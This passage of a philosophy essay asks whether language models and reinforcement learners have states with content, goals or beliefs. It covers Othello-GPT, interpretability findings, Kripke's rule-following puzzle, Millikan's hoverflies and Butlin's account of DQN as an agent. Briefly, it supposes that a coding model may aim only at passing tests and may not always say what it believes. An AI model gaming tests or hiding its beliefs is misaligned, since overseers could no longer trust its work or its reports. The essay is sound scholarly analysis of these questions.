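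The point about borrowing is more serious. A pigeon that learns to peck at a green disc also depends on a trainer to decide what to reward, but the pigeon needs the food whatever the trainer thinks. Nothing comparable makes truth matter to a language model. Cojocariu could therefore say that a state has content only if getting things right is good for the system itself. This would add a condition that not all etiological theories include. On Shea's theory, learning with feedback can give a system functions without helping it to survive.

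Cojocariu's deeper reason is that he takes grounding to consist in an organism's own experience of encountering things that matter to it, not in a history of selection. A child has seen, touched and perhaps been scratched by cats before she learns the word "cat", so the word attaches to a connection with cats that she already has. If he is right, no improvement in how judges reward a model would ground its states. But then even a suitable history of selection would not be enough, so the etiological condition isn't what excludes the model.

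### Othello-GPT

Butlin's argument about GPT-3 relied on the assumption that a system trained to predict text needs only information about text. The best-known evidence against that assumption comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how, in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

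The model learned to predict legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When the researchers removed all the games that began with one of these moves from the training data, the model did equally well on the games it had never seen.

To find out how it did this, the researchers used probes. A probe is a separate classifier that predicts some fact from a model's internal activity. These probes classified each square as black, white or empty, and they were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

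A probe could recover the board position accurately even if the model's activity contained only a record of the moves so far, because the probe itself might have learned to work out the position from them. So the researchers changed the model's activity directly, as if a disc on one square had changed colour. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in the same year that the model represents squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" rather than as black or white, and that switching a square from "yours" to "mine" also changes its predictions accordingly.

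Coelho Mollo and Millière use this as evidence that pretraining alone can give states functions that go beyond text. Many different sequences of Othello moves lead to the same position, so a model that tracks the position doesn't have to learn what can happen next separately for each sequence. More generally, there are many more possible descriptions than situations, so a network of limited size can often predict descriptions better by tracking the situations they describe. Othello has a few strict rules and most conversation doesn't, so Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pretraining may have this effect in limited domains.

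But Othello is an awkward example for the claim that a model's states can be about more than text, because the list of moves logically determines the position. A state that tracks the position therefore also tracks a complicated property of the list. If a computer program had generated all the lists without anyone playing a game, the same training would have produced the same states, with no actual board involved. Goldstein and Levinstein make a related point by comparing the rules of Othello to a grammar that permits some moves and not others. The experiment shows that predicting text can produce states that track much more than which words usually appear together, but it doesn't show that these states are about anything outside the text, as a state about a patient's skin would have to be.

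### More recent evidence

Other experiments concern facts that don't follow logically from any text. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal activity of Llama 2, a Meta language model trained only on text. Some individual units reliably encoded position or time. The model's map presumably resembles the real one because people tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so a state that tracks a place again also tracks a pattern of words.

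Ameisen et al. (2025) and Lindsey et al. (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, got from particular inputs to its outputs. When it wrote a rhyming poem, it activated possible rhyming words before it began the line that would lead to them. It answered some factual questions by combining facts it had stored separately. It also used the same core features for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and used separate machinery for each language only at the last step.

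The result about languages bears most directly on content. A state that occurs with the same concept in English, French and Chinese can't be tracking a particular word. It could still be tracking a pattern of use that the words in all three languages share, but such a pattern is much closer to what people ordinarily call a meaning.

In 2026 Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take a network's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. These "activation oracles" could detect bad behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced into a model. But an answer in English has to use human concepts, and Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that the contents of a model's states may not match any human concepts. Training may have led the model to divide the world into categories that are useful for prediction but have no name in any language.

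Some evidence is less favourable to the idea that models represent the world in an orderly way. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work from 2024 suggesting that Othello-GPT chooses moves partly by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. They also cite a study by Vafa and colleagues from the same year, in which models that did well on existing tests had internal models of varying coherence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models sometimes stop relying on memorised facts and develop a circuit that connects them, but it concludes that their understanding is still radically different from ours.

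### What these experiments say about function

A probe shows that a state correlates with something, and an intervention shows that the model uses the state. Neither shows why the state is there, which on an etiological theory helps determine its content. A model that got the same weights by accident would give the same results in every probe and intervention, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would represent nothing.

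In practice, the gap between a state's present role and its history isn't very wide. If a network was trained to predict legal moves and uses a particular state to do so, the obvious explanation is that training strengthened the state because it helped. Researchers can also study how a mechanism develops during training. Nanda and colleagues did this with a network learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the network memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method that treats numbers as positions on a circle, and it then lost the memorised answers. A study like this shows when a mechanism appeared and what it improved, so it is evidence about the mechanism's history as well as its present role.

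Even a complete history of training might not settle whether a state is about a fact or about the wording that goes with it, since the two may have coincided throughout. Experiments can narrow the possibilities. Suppose researchers found a state in a model that seemed to track who was king before John, and then gave the model a passage in the style of the unreliable website. If the model predicted "Henry" while the state still indicated Richard, the state would not be tracking the next word. But it might be tracking what reliable writers say, and reliable writers nearly always say what is true. To choose between those contents, we need a theory of content, and the theories disagree. (*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) looks for the answer in similarities between the structure of a model's states and the structure of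 the world.)

### Meaningful words without meaningful states

Grindrod doubts that pretraining gives a model's inner states the right kind of function, because a model could presumably learn to predict text very well even in an invented language whose words referred to nothing. But an etiological theorist can deny that this tells us much about real models, because the two models would have different histories, and only the real model's training text had patterns that came from the world. Similarly, two people on Putnam's Earth and Twin Earth can have the same skill in using the word "water" and still mean different things by it.

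Grindrod's more original claim is that a model's outputs can be meaningful even if its inner states lack the kind of content that thoughts have. An ant that happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand hasn't said anything about Nero. Grindrod uses Millikan's theory of language to argue that a language model is not in the same position as the ant.

According to Millikan, words and grammatical forms survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers. For example, people go on using indicative sentences partly because such sentences often give hearers true beliefs. A use of a word has its usual meaning if it belongs to a lineage of earlier uses, which means that someone or something reproduced the word partly because of what those uses achieved. The speaker needs no special intention at the time. The ant's marks don't belong to such a lineage, because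 they resemble words only by coincidence. Grindrod argues that a language model's words do, because training makes the model sensitive to what people have used each word for, and this helps to explain why the model produces the word now.

He contrasts this with a crude program that chooses each word based only on the previous word. He thinks such a program learns too little about why people use words for its output to be meaningful. But the difference seems to be one of degree, since the crude program also copies words that people wrote because they were useful. A photocopier does the same, and a photocopied warning still means what the original meant. If copying is enough for meaning, meaningful output is quite easy to produce.

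Grindrod gets a similar result from Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished between the producers of a naming practice, who can recognise the person named and add information about him, and the consumers, who only pick up the information in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but can still use it to talk about Aristotle. On this account, language models are consumers of every name they use. This keeps part of Cojocariu's view, because the models depend on people who deal with the world directly, but on this account the models' words are not empty.

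Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject Grindrod's conclusion. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain kinds of intention, and that language models can't plausibly have them. Grindrod acknowledges that intentions might be needed in some cases. What a person means by "that" often depends on what she intends to pick out or is pointing at, and a language model has little besides the surrounding text to rely on. He suggests that communicative intentions may be one way for words to get their meaning, and that a language model's words get theirs in another way.

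If Grindrod is right, a chatbot's sentence "You have a rash" may be about a rash, and true or false depending on the user's skin. But a printed leaflet can also contain true sentences about rashes, and it has no beliefs. For the chatbot to believe that the user has a rash, one of its internal states would have to play the role of a belief and also be about the user's skin. The meaning of the chatbot's words doesn't establish either.

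## Do the norms of belief and action depend on history too?

A state can represent that a user has a rash without being a belief that he has one, because a fear or a hope can have the same content. *Norms of Intentionality*, a paper on whether content involves norms, illustrates what else a belief needs. Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory and gets parts of the city wrong. José, a city planner, draws a plan that would change exactly those parts. By coincidence, the drawings are identical, molecule for molecule. Their differences from the city are mistakes in Joe's map but not in José's plan, because only the map is supposed to match the city as it is.

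A machine has beliefs only if some of its states are supposed to match the world, as maps are, and desires only if some are supposed to bring the world into line with them, as plans are. Ordinary functionalists explain the difference between beliefs and desires by how a system uses its states now. Etiological theorists think present use can't explain why a state is supposed to do either, and one of their arguments starts from a puzzle about arithmetic.

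### Mistakes and different habits

Saul Kripke published the puzzle in 1982 as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it roughly as follows. Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where:

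x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, Jones should have answered 5. She can't refute him by citing her past answers, since addition and "quaddition" agree on all of them. She might reply that she learned a general rule, but the sceptic can give the words of that rule a deviant meaning too.

The obvious reply, which a functionalist who defines mental states by what they tend to cause would naturally give, is that Jones is disposed to answer 125 and not 5. Kripke had three objections. First, Jones's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits her dispositions as well as addition does. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine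 what he means, he has correctly worked out a different function. Third, the meaning of "plus" seems to determine what Jones should say, but her dispositions determine only what she would say.

Simon Blackburn answers the first objection by pointing out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps Jones is likewise disposed to add numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be just as it is now on Alpha Centauri, while Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

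Jared Warren answers the second objection by saying that what counts is how people reliably respond in normal conditions, when they aren't drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. But Smith may forget to carry even when he is sober. To exclude every error, Warren apparently has to count conditions as normal only when people answer as their meaning requires, which assumes what he set out to explain.

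Kripke thought a similar difficulty refuted functionalism. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a lecture Kripke gave in 1984. Physical machines carry out programs imperfectly. Suppose a machine built to Block's Coke table occasionally takes a dime and gives nothing. It could be following that table with faults, or perfectly following a longer table that includes the lost dimes. Physics doesn't settle which, because a device malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to run. The designers' intentions settle the matter for a vending machine, but nobody designed the brain. So a functionalist seems to have no grounds for saying that a brain runs one program with occasional slips rather than another with none.

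*Kripke on functionalism and automata* replies that the usual definition of computing a function, applied to physical systems, escapes this criticism and isn't circular. Burgess doubts that natural selection could supply what a designer would. He says that animals whose hearts pump well leave more offspring, but that this tells us what hearts do, not what they are for. Etiological theorists of function disagree, so for them evolution can take the designer's place.

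### What a hoverfly is supposed to do

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, answers Kripke with the example of the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts off to intercept passing females. He turns through an angle equal to the position of the female's image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, the calculation is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he should turn 130 degrees away from it. He has an inherited mechanism that makes him follow this rule, though he almost certainly doesn't represent the rule. The mechanism spread because following the rule brought males and females together.

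Suppose that no passing female's image has ever moved at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Then a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that the male stays put at those speeds, fits every successful chase in history. Millikan argues that it still isn't the rule he is supposed to follow, because the exception does nothing to explain why his ancestors succeeded. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because of the lining, and its color is no part of the explanation.

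Even if every normal male had a blind spot at those speeds, and so was disposed to stay put, he would be failing to do what he was supposed to do, because staying put never helped his ancestors reproduce. This provides a standard that a creature's actual dispositions can fail to meet, which Kripke said dispositions could not provide.

The argument assumes that the exception is an added complication. Millikan accepts that this depends on a distinction in nature between genuine properties and artificial ones. But David Lewis used the same distinction without appealing to history. He held that adding is a more natural thing to intend than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that any notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Even if one does, it helps more with Jones than with Smith. Adding each column without carrying is quite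 a simple function, and it fits Smith's answers better than addition does. If 28 is a mistake, something besides his dispositions and the simplicity of the function must make it one, and his schooling is a good candidate.

Nobody's ancestors survived by working out 68 + 57, so Millikan has to explain how inherited purposes lead to learned ones. A rat that becomes ill within a few hours of eating something will avoid anything with that taste afterwards. If a rat eats soap and falls ill, this inherited rule means that it is now supposed to avoid anything that tastes like soap, even if no rat has eaten soap before and even if an infection caused the illness. Millikan thinks that people come to mean addition in a similar way, through ordinary arithmetic lessons and very general inherited mechanisms for forming concepts. She leaves it to psychologists to describe these mechanisms. Until someone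 does, we have a reason to think that history could make people mean addition rather than one of its rivals, but no demonstration that it does.

### Truth, evidence and usefulness

A male hoverfly can fail by turning through the wrong angle, or by turning through the right angle but chasing a bird. Millikan calls the rule about the image a proximal rule, which is a means of following the distal rule "If you see a female, catch it". She thinks the same distinction applies to thought and speech. The distal rule for "It is snowing in Atlanta" is to think or say it only if it is snowing in Atlanta. The proximal rules concern how to respond to what one sees, hears and already thinks. Someone who trusts a usually reliable weather report that happens to be wrong has followed good proximal rules but not the distal one.

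This gives an etiological version of the distinction between a reasonable belief and a true one. It also implies that two thinkers can share a distal rule without sharing the proximal ones, just as two chemists can use different tests for acid and both be right or wrong about acid. A machine could then reach the same belief as a person through completely different processing, though many functionalists would not allow that much variety.

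A common objection is that selection favours useful beliefs, not true ones. Male hoverflies seem to illustrate this, since they chase pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges. A quick response matters more to them than a careful one. Millikan can reply, as Papineau does about false alarms, that only the chases after females left descendants, so the function of the chasing is still to catch females.

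That reply protects the standard of truth better than it protects standards of evidence. Selection favoured males that give chase readily, so a male who chases a pebble is following his proximal rule perfectly. Suppose that people inherited a similar readiness to see a snake in every coil of rope. Someone who jumped to that conclusion would have a false belief based on what we ordinarily consider poor evidence, yet he would have formed it just as he was supposed to. A defender could say that people learn their standards of evidence, and that schools and laboratories reward inferences that lead to the truth. But then much of what we call good reasoning depends on a person's education rather than on what evolution favoured.

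### Does a function give anyone a reason?

Selection presumably favoured a taste for sugar because it led our ancestors to ripe fruit, but that doesn't mean anyone ought to eat more sugar. Critics argue similarly that even if our belief-forming mechanisms spread because they produced true beliefs, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to believe what is true. *The normativity problem* argues that evolved functions don't supply the norms that determinate content requires.

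Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin claim that teleosemantics explains only a relation to the world that is poorer than genuine content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection requires content to be capable of truth and falsity and to be intensional, meaning roughly that it presents things in one way rather than another. The objection succeeds only if teleosemantics has to meet both requirements.

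The simplest defence is to do without the stronger "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories treat functional norms as descriptive, not prescriptive. Saying that a heart is supposed to pump describes its history and doesn't tell anyone to do anything. Several philosophers, including Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi, deny in any case that meaning is normative in the stronger sense. One can hold that "blue" applies correctly only to some things without thinking that this alone obliges anyone to do anything.

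*Norms of Intentionality* still uses the word "norm" but denies that norms of this kind have to guide anyone. For example, a map of Eugene ought to match Eugene, even though a map can't follow instructions. The paper adds that if a belief had content only because the believer was deliberately following a rule, the believer would already need thoughts with content to follow it.

These replies are good enough for a theory of content, which needs only a difference between getting things right and getting them wrong, but they don't explain why a thinker should care about the difference. One explanation is that true beliefs usually help people get what they want. DiDomenico, in a thesis on practical rationality, looks for a more direct connection with history, and proposes that the capacity to represent things as reasons for action has its own function, which is a source of norms for action. If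 being a believer requires responding to reasons and not just having states that can be false, a machine would need something like this capacity as well.

### One network that labels and one that plays

Action introduces another standard, because an agent can fail to achieve its goals. A heart can fail too, but it has no goals. Butlin argues that only some histories give a whole system goals, as opposed to giving its parts functions. He mainly contrasts AlexNet, the image classifier, with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do.

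AlexNet was trained by comparing its classification of each picture with the correct label, and its output didn't affect which picture came next. DQN learned to play video games from rewards. It took the pixels on the screen as input, output joystick moves, and received the change in the game's score as its reward. This reward didn't show which move would have been right, and each move affected the input DQN received next.

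In many games a move that scores nothing makes a high score possible later. DQN therefore estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward that it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each move it calculates what researchers call the temporal difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

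Suppose that a player can either pick up a key, which scores nothing, or take a coin, which scores 6 points and ends the game. DQN's estimate for the key is only 4, so it prefers the coin. While exploring, it tries the key and reaches a door, where the best action has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is:

0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5

The error is positive, so DQN raises its estimate for the key. If it adds half the error, the estimate goes from 4 to 6.5, and DQN now prefers the key to the coin. The next time it reaches the key, it will tend to raise its estimate for the move that brought it there, so credit passes back along the whole sequence. (This is a simplification. DQN changes the weights of a network, not separate entries in a list.)

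DQN has learned to pick up the key because of what that leads to. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and thinks it makes DQN an agent. On his theory, an agent must have learned to respond selectively to its inputs, and the learning must have been sensitive to how the agent's outputs affect later inputs and contribute to success over a whole episode. AlexNet satisfies Dretske's three conditions, but its "panda" answers don't lead to anything that its training could take into account.

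| System | Does it learn? | Is the learning sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs? | Does it have goals? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No |
| A robot programmed to cross one particular maze | No | No | No |
| A system that learns which slot machine pays best | Yes | No | No |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A network trained to copy DQN's moves | Yes | No | No |

Butlin doesn't require agents to learn by any particular method, and counts systems that use either R-Max or Monte Carlo control as agents. R-Max builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict several steps ahead. Monte Carlo control plays many games to the end, records how much reward followed each action in each situation, and comes to choose the actions with the highest average reward. It never represents where an action leads, but the action's consequences affect its average.

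He excludes the slot-machine learner because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. This is one of the theory's less convincing results, because a system that tries ten machines and settles on the one that pays best seems to be pursuing something, even if it never has to plan. By the same reasoning, a simple robot that learned to peck at red pellets would lack goals if each new pellet arrived regardless of what it had done.

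### The copy that plays just as well

Suppose engineers record DQN's move on every kind of screen and train a second network to give the same outputs. The copy picks up the key whenever DQN would. Butlin denies that the copy has goals, because its training supplied the correct move for each screen, just as AlexNet's supplied the correct label for each picture. What lies behind the door helps explain the copy's behaviour only because it helps explain where the training examples came from.

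An input-output functionalist can't accept this verdict, since the two systems behave alike. A functionalist who cares about internal processing might accept it in some cases, because DQN compares estimates of future reward, while the copy may only connect screens with moves. But the engineers could also train the copy to reproduce DQN's estimates, and in principle it could end up with the same weights. In that case, if only present organisation matters, either both systems have goals or neither does. A teleofunctionalist can agree with Butlin, because on that view the role that defines a goal can include its history.

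Even someone who accepts an etiological condition could reject Butlin's verdict on the copy. If the engineers had copied DQN's weights as a file instead of training a second network, the goals would presumably have survived, just as functions seem to when engineers move a network's weights. With either method, the copy picks up the key because doing so brought rewards to the original. Butlin therefore needs to explain why copying by example breaks the connection with those rewards when copying a file does not. Perhaps neither breaks it on Millikan's broad definition of a function, which lets a copy inherit the function of what it copies.

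A functionalist might prefer to define goals by what a system is able to learn now. If the game's designers change it so that the key no longer opens the door, a DQN that is still learning will gradually stop picking up the key, but the copy will continue. The two systems differ here in what they would do in future, not in how they came about. Butlin finds this approach somewhat attractive but rejects it, partly because he thinks an output is an action because of how it was caused. The approach also implies that DQN ceases to be an agent when engineers freeze its weights, even if it goes on playing as before. That may be less strange than it sounds, because a frozen DQN would never stop collecting the key, even if it no longer opened the door, and we don't expect something that wants to get through a door to behave that way.

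### Language models that learn by acting

In 2022 Butlin also denied that pretrained language models were agents. In pretraining, a model's predictions have no effect on the text that comes next. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Choosing a word for its effect on later text could then be useful, but pretraining never rewarded the model for doing so.

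Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning makes the verdict less clear. Suppose a chatbot receives a single reward for a whole answer. If each word counts as an output, the chatbot's outputs affect its later inputs and the reward depends on the sequence, so it seems to satisfy Butlin's theory. If the whole answer counts as one output, the chatbot is more like the slot-machine learner. Butlin's discussion of translation systems favours the second way of counting. Some of these systems compare several possible sentences before producing one, and he treats the whole sentence as the output.

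Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. A model learning to repair software might open a file, change a line, run some tests and try again, and receive a reward only if the tests finally pass. The model's outputs then affect its later inputs on either way of counting. A training method resembles Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts, if it makes every step of a successful attempt more likely. Opening the file brings no reward by itself, but the model learns to do it because it contributes to passing the tests. A model with this history therefore seems to have goals by Butlin's standard, at least in the behaviour this training shaped.

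The standard doesn't determine exactly what the goal is. It might be working software or just passing tests, and the training may have rewarded both equally. Developers can train a smaller model to imitate records of a larger one's work, which makes the smaller model a supervised copy. On Butlin's view of copies, two coding assistants might then repair the same program by the same steps, though only one of them would be pursuing a goal.

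### Can a chatbot aim at the truth?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT aims at the truth and that its training helps explain why. People wrote most of its training text to say something true, so the text is largely true, and a network that learns to produce similar text will mostly produce truths too. Cappelen and Dever compare this with the way children pick up truthful habits of speech from the people around them.

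Cappelen and Dever admit that ChatGPT's aim doesn't fit either of the usual models. ChatGPT has no ancestors whose survival could give it an evolved function, and its designers didn't choose its weights. But training tends to keep the weights that score well. Cappelen and Dever think it would be unacceptably human-centred to say that feedback can create aims in evolution but not in training.

The point about feedback is fair, but it doesn't show that the model's aim is truth. On an etiological theory, the aim depends on what the weights did to score well, and in pretraining they scored well by matching the text, mistakes included. The writers' honesty explains why the text is largely true, but it doesn't follow that the model shares their aim, any more than a clerk who copies out honest witnesses' statements is trying to find out what happened. Fine-tuning that rewards true answers would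 better support the claim that the model aims at truth.

Emma Borg holds that the norm for a language model's outputs is plausibility, not truth, since the models produce plausible falsehoods and then invent evidence for them. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are also biased and careless with the truth, and we don't conclude that they never aim at it. Their reply shows that a speaker can aim at the truth and still often say false things. But on Borg's view, too, a chatbot could be right most of the time, because the truth is usually plausible. To decide between the two views, we would need cases where the truth sounds implausible, and evidence of which answer training rewarded.

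Cappelen and Dever's argument doesn't depend entirely on history. They say they aren't functionalists, and they start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. People knew that animals had aims long before they learned that natural selection explained them, and Cappelen and Dever think we should proceed in the same way with chatbots. An opponent who doubts the starting observation will find the history much less persuasive. "Aim" also has more than one sense. A pretrained model might aim at the truth in the sense in which a heart aims to circulate blood, without having any goals in Butlin's sense.

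### How stable is a chatbot's behaviour?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states with content, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. On most theories, beliefs and desires must also dispose a system to act in fairly stable ways. Interpretationists, such as Dennett and Davidson, think that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Representationalists, such as Fodor and Dretske, require internal states that play the right roles in producing behaviour.

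Some of the evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Mei and colleagues reported in 2024 that an earlier version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after playing the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but it tended to accept less as a responder after making the offers. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they divide a large task into parts, write a plan, follow it, and revise it when something goes wrong. We naturally explain this by saying that an agent believes a certain file contains an error and wants to fix it.

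Goldstein and Levinstein see several difficulties. A user's instructions set the agent's goals, and each session typically starts without memory of earlier ones. Pretraining, fine-tuning and instructions may also pull its behaviour in different directions, leaving it with conflicting tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first two difficulties don't seem very serious, because an employee can want to finish a job that someone else assigned, and a person who can't form new memories still has beliefs and desires during a conversation.

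They consider instability the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to credit the model with a single goal that it pursues by various means. One response is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that explains all its different answers, and that it doesn't always say what it believes. Both responses need more evidence about how far a model's plans survive changes in the prompt. Representationalists may be better placed to settle the matter, because researchers can examine a model's internal states directly. But researchers still disagree about whether models even distinguish internally between truth and falsehood.

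On an etiological account, some of this instability could be compatible with a model having desires. If training favoured a state because it guided the model towards finishing its tasks, the state could still be a desire when a prompt stops it from doing so, because the failure may be a malfunction. But this reasoning doesn't apply to instability that was present throughout training. A state has the function of guiding action only if it did so often enough for training to favour it, and tests of the model's present behaviour aren't enough to establish that.

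## Can content be fixed without history?

A functionalist who wants to explain content without appealing to history still has to explain how a state can be wrong. Suppose engineers train a language model only to predict text, and a hospital then uses it for triage, which means deciding how soon each patient needs to see a doctor. One of the model's internal states, R, becomes active when patients describe rashes, and it makes the model more likely to recommend an appointment. A man whose ankle has been stained by dye from a new sock types that he has a red patch there, R becomes active, and the model recommends that he come in that afternoon.

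R is wrong if it represents that the man has a rash, but right if it represents that he has described one or that the conversation is likely to turn to ointment. On an etiological theory, what R represents depends on why training favoured R. On other theories, it depends on the model's present organisation, how the model would correct itself, or what people use the model for.

### Contributing to a capacity

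The simplest option is to use Cummins's causal-role functions. R helps explain the model's capacity to sort patients, because R correlates with rashes and the model's recommendations depend on R. One could conclude that R represents rashes and would do so even in a duplicate of the model that formed by chance.

But R also helps to explain other capacities. The model can sort patients by what they report, and it can continue a message in a plausible way. Relative to either of these capacities, R worked correctly when it responded to the man with the dyed ankle. Cummins's account doesn't single out one capacity as the one the model is supposed to have, so R's response was a mistake relative to one analysis but not another.

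Measuring R more carefully wouldn't help. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with prismatic glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. Someone who puts them on will at first reach left for things on her right, and we would naturally say that her visual system is misrepresenting where they are. Yet her visual states carry as much information about her surroundings as before, so to find the mistake we have to consider what she is trying to do. Similarly, information about the texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat looking for the way to some food but useful to one looking for a place to climb out.

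Causal-role functions explain how a state contributes to a goal, but they don't determine the goal. Survival is an obvious candidate that doesn't involve the past.

### Staying in existence

Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno and others have developed organisational theories of function, on which a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body feeds and repairs the heart. The heart's noise does not help to maintain the body, so making noise is not one of the heart's functions. A candle flame also maintains itself, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but defenders of these theories exclude it by requiring a system to have several parts that make different contributions.

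Ancestors play no role in this account. When Lalor's accidental duplicate appears with a blocked artery, something is wrong with his heart, because his body can't last long without a working one. One could adapt Papineau's scheme for content in the same way. If the duplicate is thirsty and drinks from a bottle, the state that guides his hand represents whatever has to be in the bottle for the drink to help keep him alive. If the bottle contains antifreeze, he has made a mistake.

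The account has more trouble with parts that have stopped contributing. A patient on a heart-lung machine stays alive whatever his heart does, so on a strict reading his heart has lost its function. Yet a surgeon would say that the heart was failing, which implies that it still has a function. A defender can reply that hearts keep other people alive. But the defender then has to explain what makes this organ a heart, and the usual answer is that it descends from other hearts, which is a fact about its history.

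Organisational theories probably exclude the hospital's model, because nothing R does keeps the model in existence. Technicians replace the broken disks, the hospital pays for the electricity, and the weights would stay on the disks even if every patient got bad advice. The model wouldn't count as maintaining itself just because the hospital would stop using it if its advice were bad. People also throw out can openers that won't open cans, and a can opener doesn't maintain itself. Cojocariu is close to the organisational position because he treats grounding as something organisms achieve. On these theories, a robot that found its own power and repaired its own parts might have states with content on its first day, even if an engineer had wired every connection, though Dretske would have denied that.

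A blog essay, *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, suggests a less demanding source for the standard, the way an artefact compensates for disturbances. If a telescope keeps turning to hold one star in view and a passing satellite draws it away, it has lost its target. The essay argues that this can be so without anyone's explicit intention. But we can also describe the telescope as keeping a bright dot in the middle of its sensor, and on that description following the satellite is a success. The frog's state raised the same problem, and compensation alone doesn't solve it.

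### What would help

Bence Nanay defines functions by possibilities instead of history. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness in situations fairly similar to the actual one. A diseased heart isn't pumping, but its owner would be better off if it were, so pumping is still its function. This account doesn't appeal to ancestors, yet it allows for permanent malfunction, which is hard to accommodate in organisational theories.

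Nanay still has to specify which possible situations count in determining an organ's function. A man with diabetes would benefit if his spleen made insulin, yet that isn't what his spleen is for. Nanay can answer that too much would have to change before a spleen could make insulin. But just as much might have to change before a badly malformed heart could pump. We are tempted to count that as the smaller change because hearts normally pump, but a theory of function is supposed to explain what is normal for a heart.

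It is also unclear what fitness would mean for a language model. If it means the number of copies in use, R has the function of doing whatever would make hospitals want more copies, which might be reassuring patients rather than tracking their rashes. If it means something else, we have to say who would benefit if R tracked rashes. The patients and the hospital would, but their interests aren't the model's.

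### Learning from mistakes

Buckner thinks content depends on where a system's learning is heading. He defines a representation's content in a given environment as the property it is likely to indicate better if properly functioning error-correction learning revises it.

Buckner's daughter saw her first tiger at age three and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, but Buckner says that her concept was about cats and that she was wrong about the tiger, because she was almost certain to learn the difference. This answers Fodor's question to Dretske about when errors start to count. A learner can make mistakes at any stage, provided she has learned enough to be heading towards a particular concept.

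Nobody has to tell the learner what that concept is. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects feathers and quacking. When they don't appear, he learns to give more weight to some features and less to others. His concept will probably settle on ducks eventually, because the features of real ducks reliably occur together, and a concept that fits such a cluster makes better predictions. A frog that would keep snapping at pellets forever can't correct itself this way, so Buckner concludes that it lacks this kind of content, though it may have simpler kinds.

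He also argues that the theory helps settle disputes about animals. Ravens hide food more quickly when a rival is watching, but it was unclear whether they represent what the rival sees or only the direction of its gaze. In 2016 Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner reported training ravens to spy on hidden food through a peephole. The ravens later hid food while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven next door. If the peephole was open, they behaved as if a rival could see them, although there was no gaze to observe. Buckner takes this to show that their earlier states were already about seeing, because the ravens could extend those states to a new sign of seeing.

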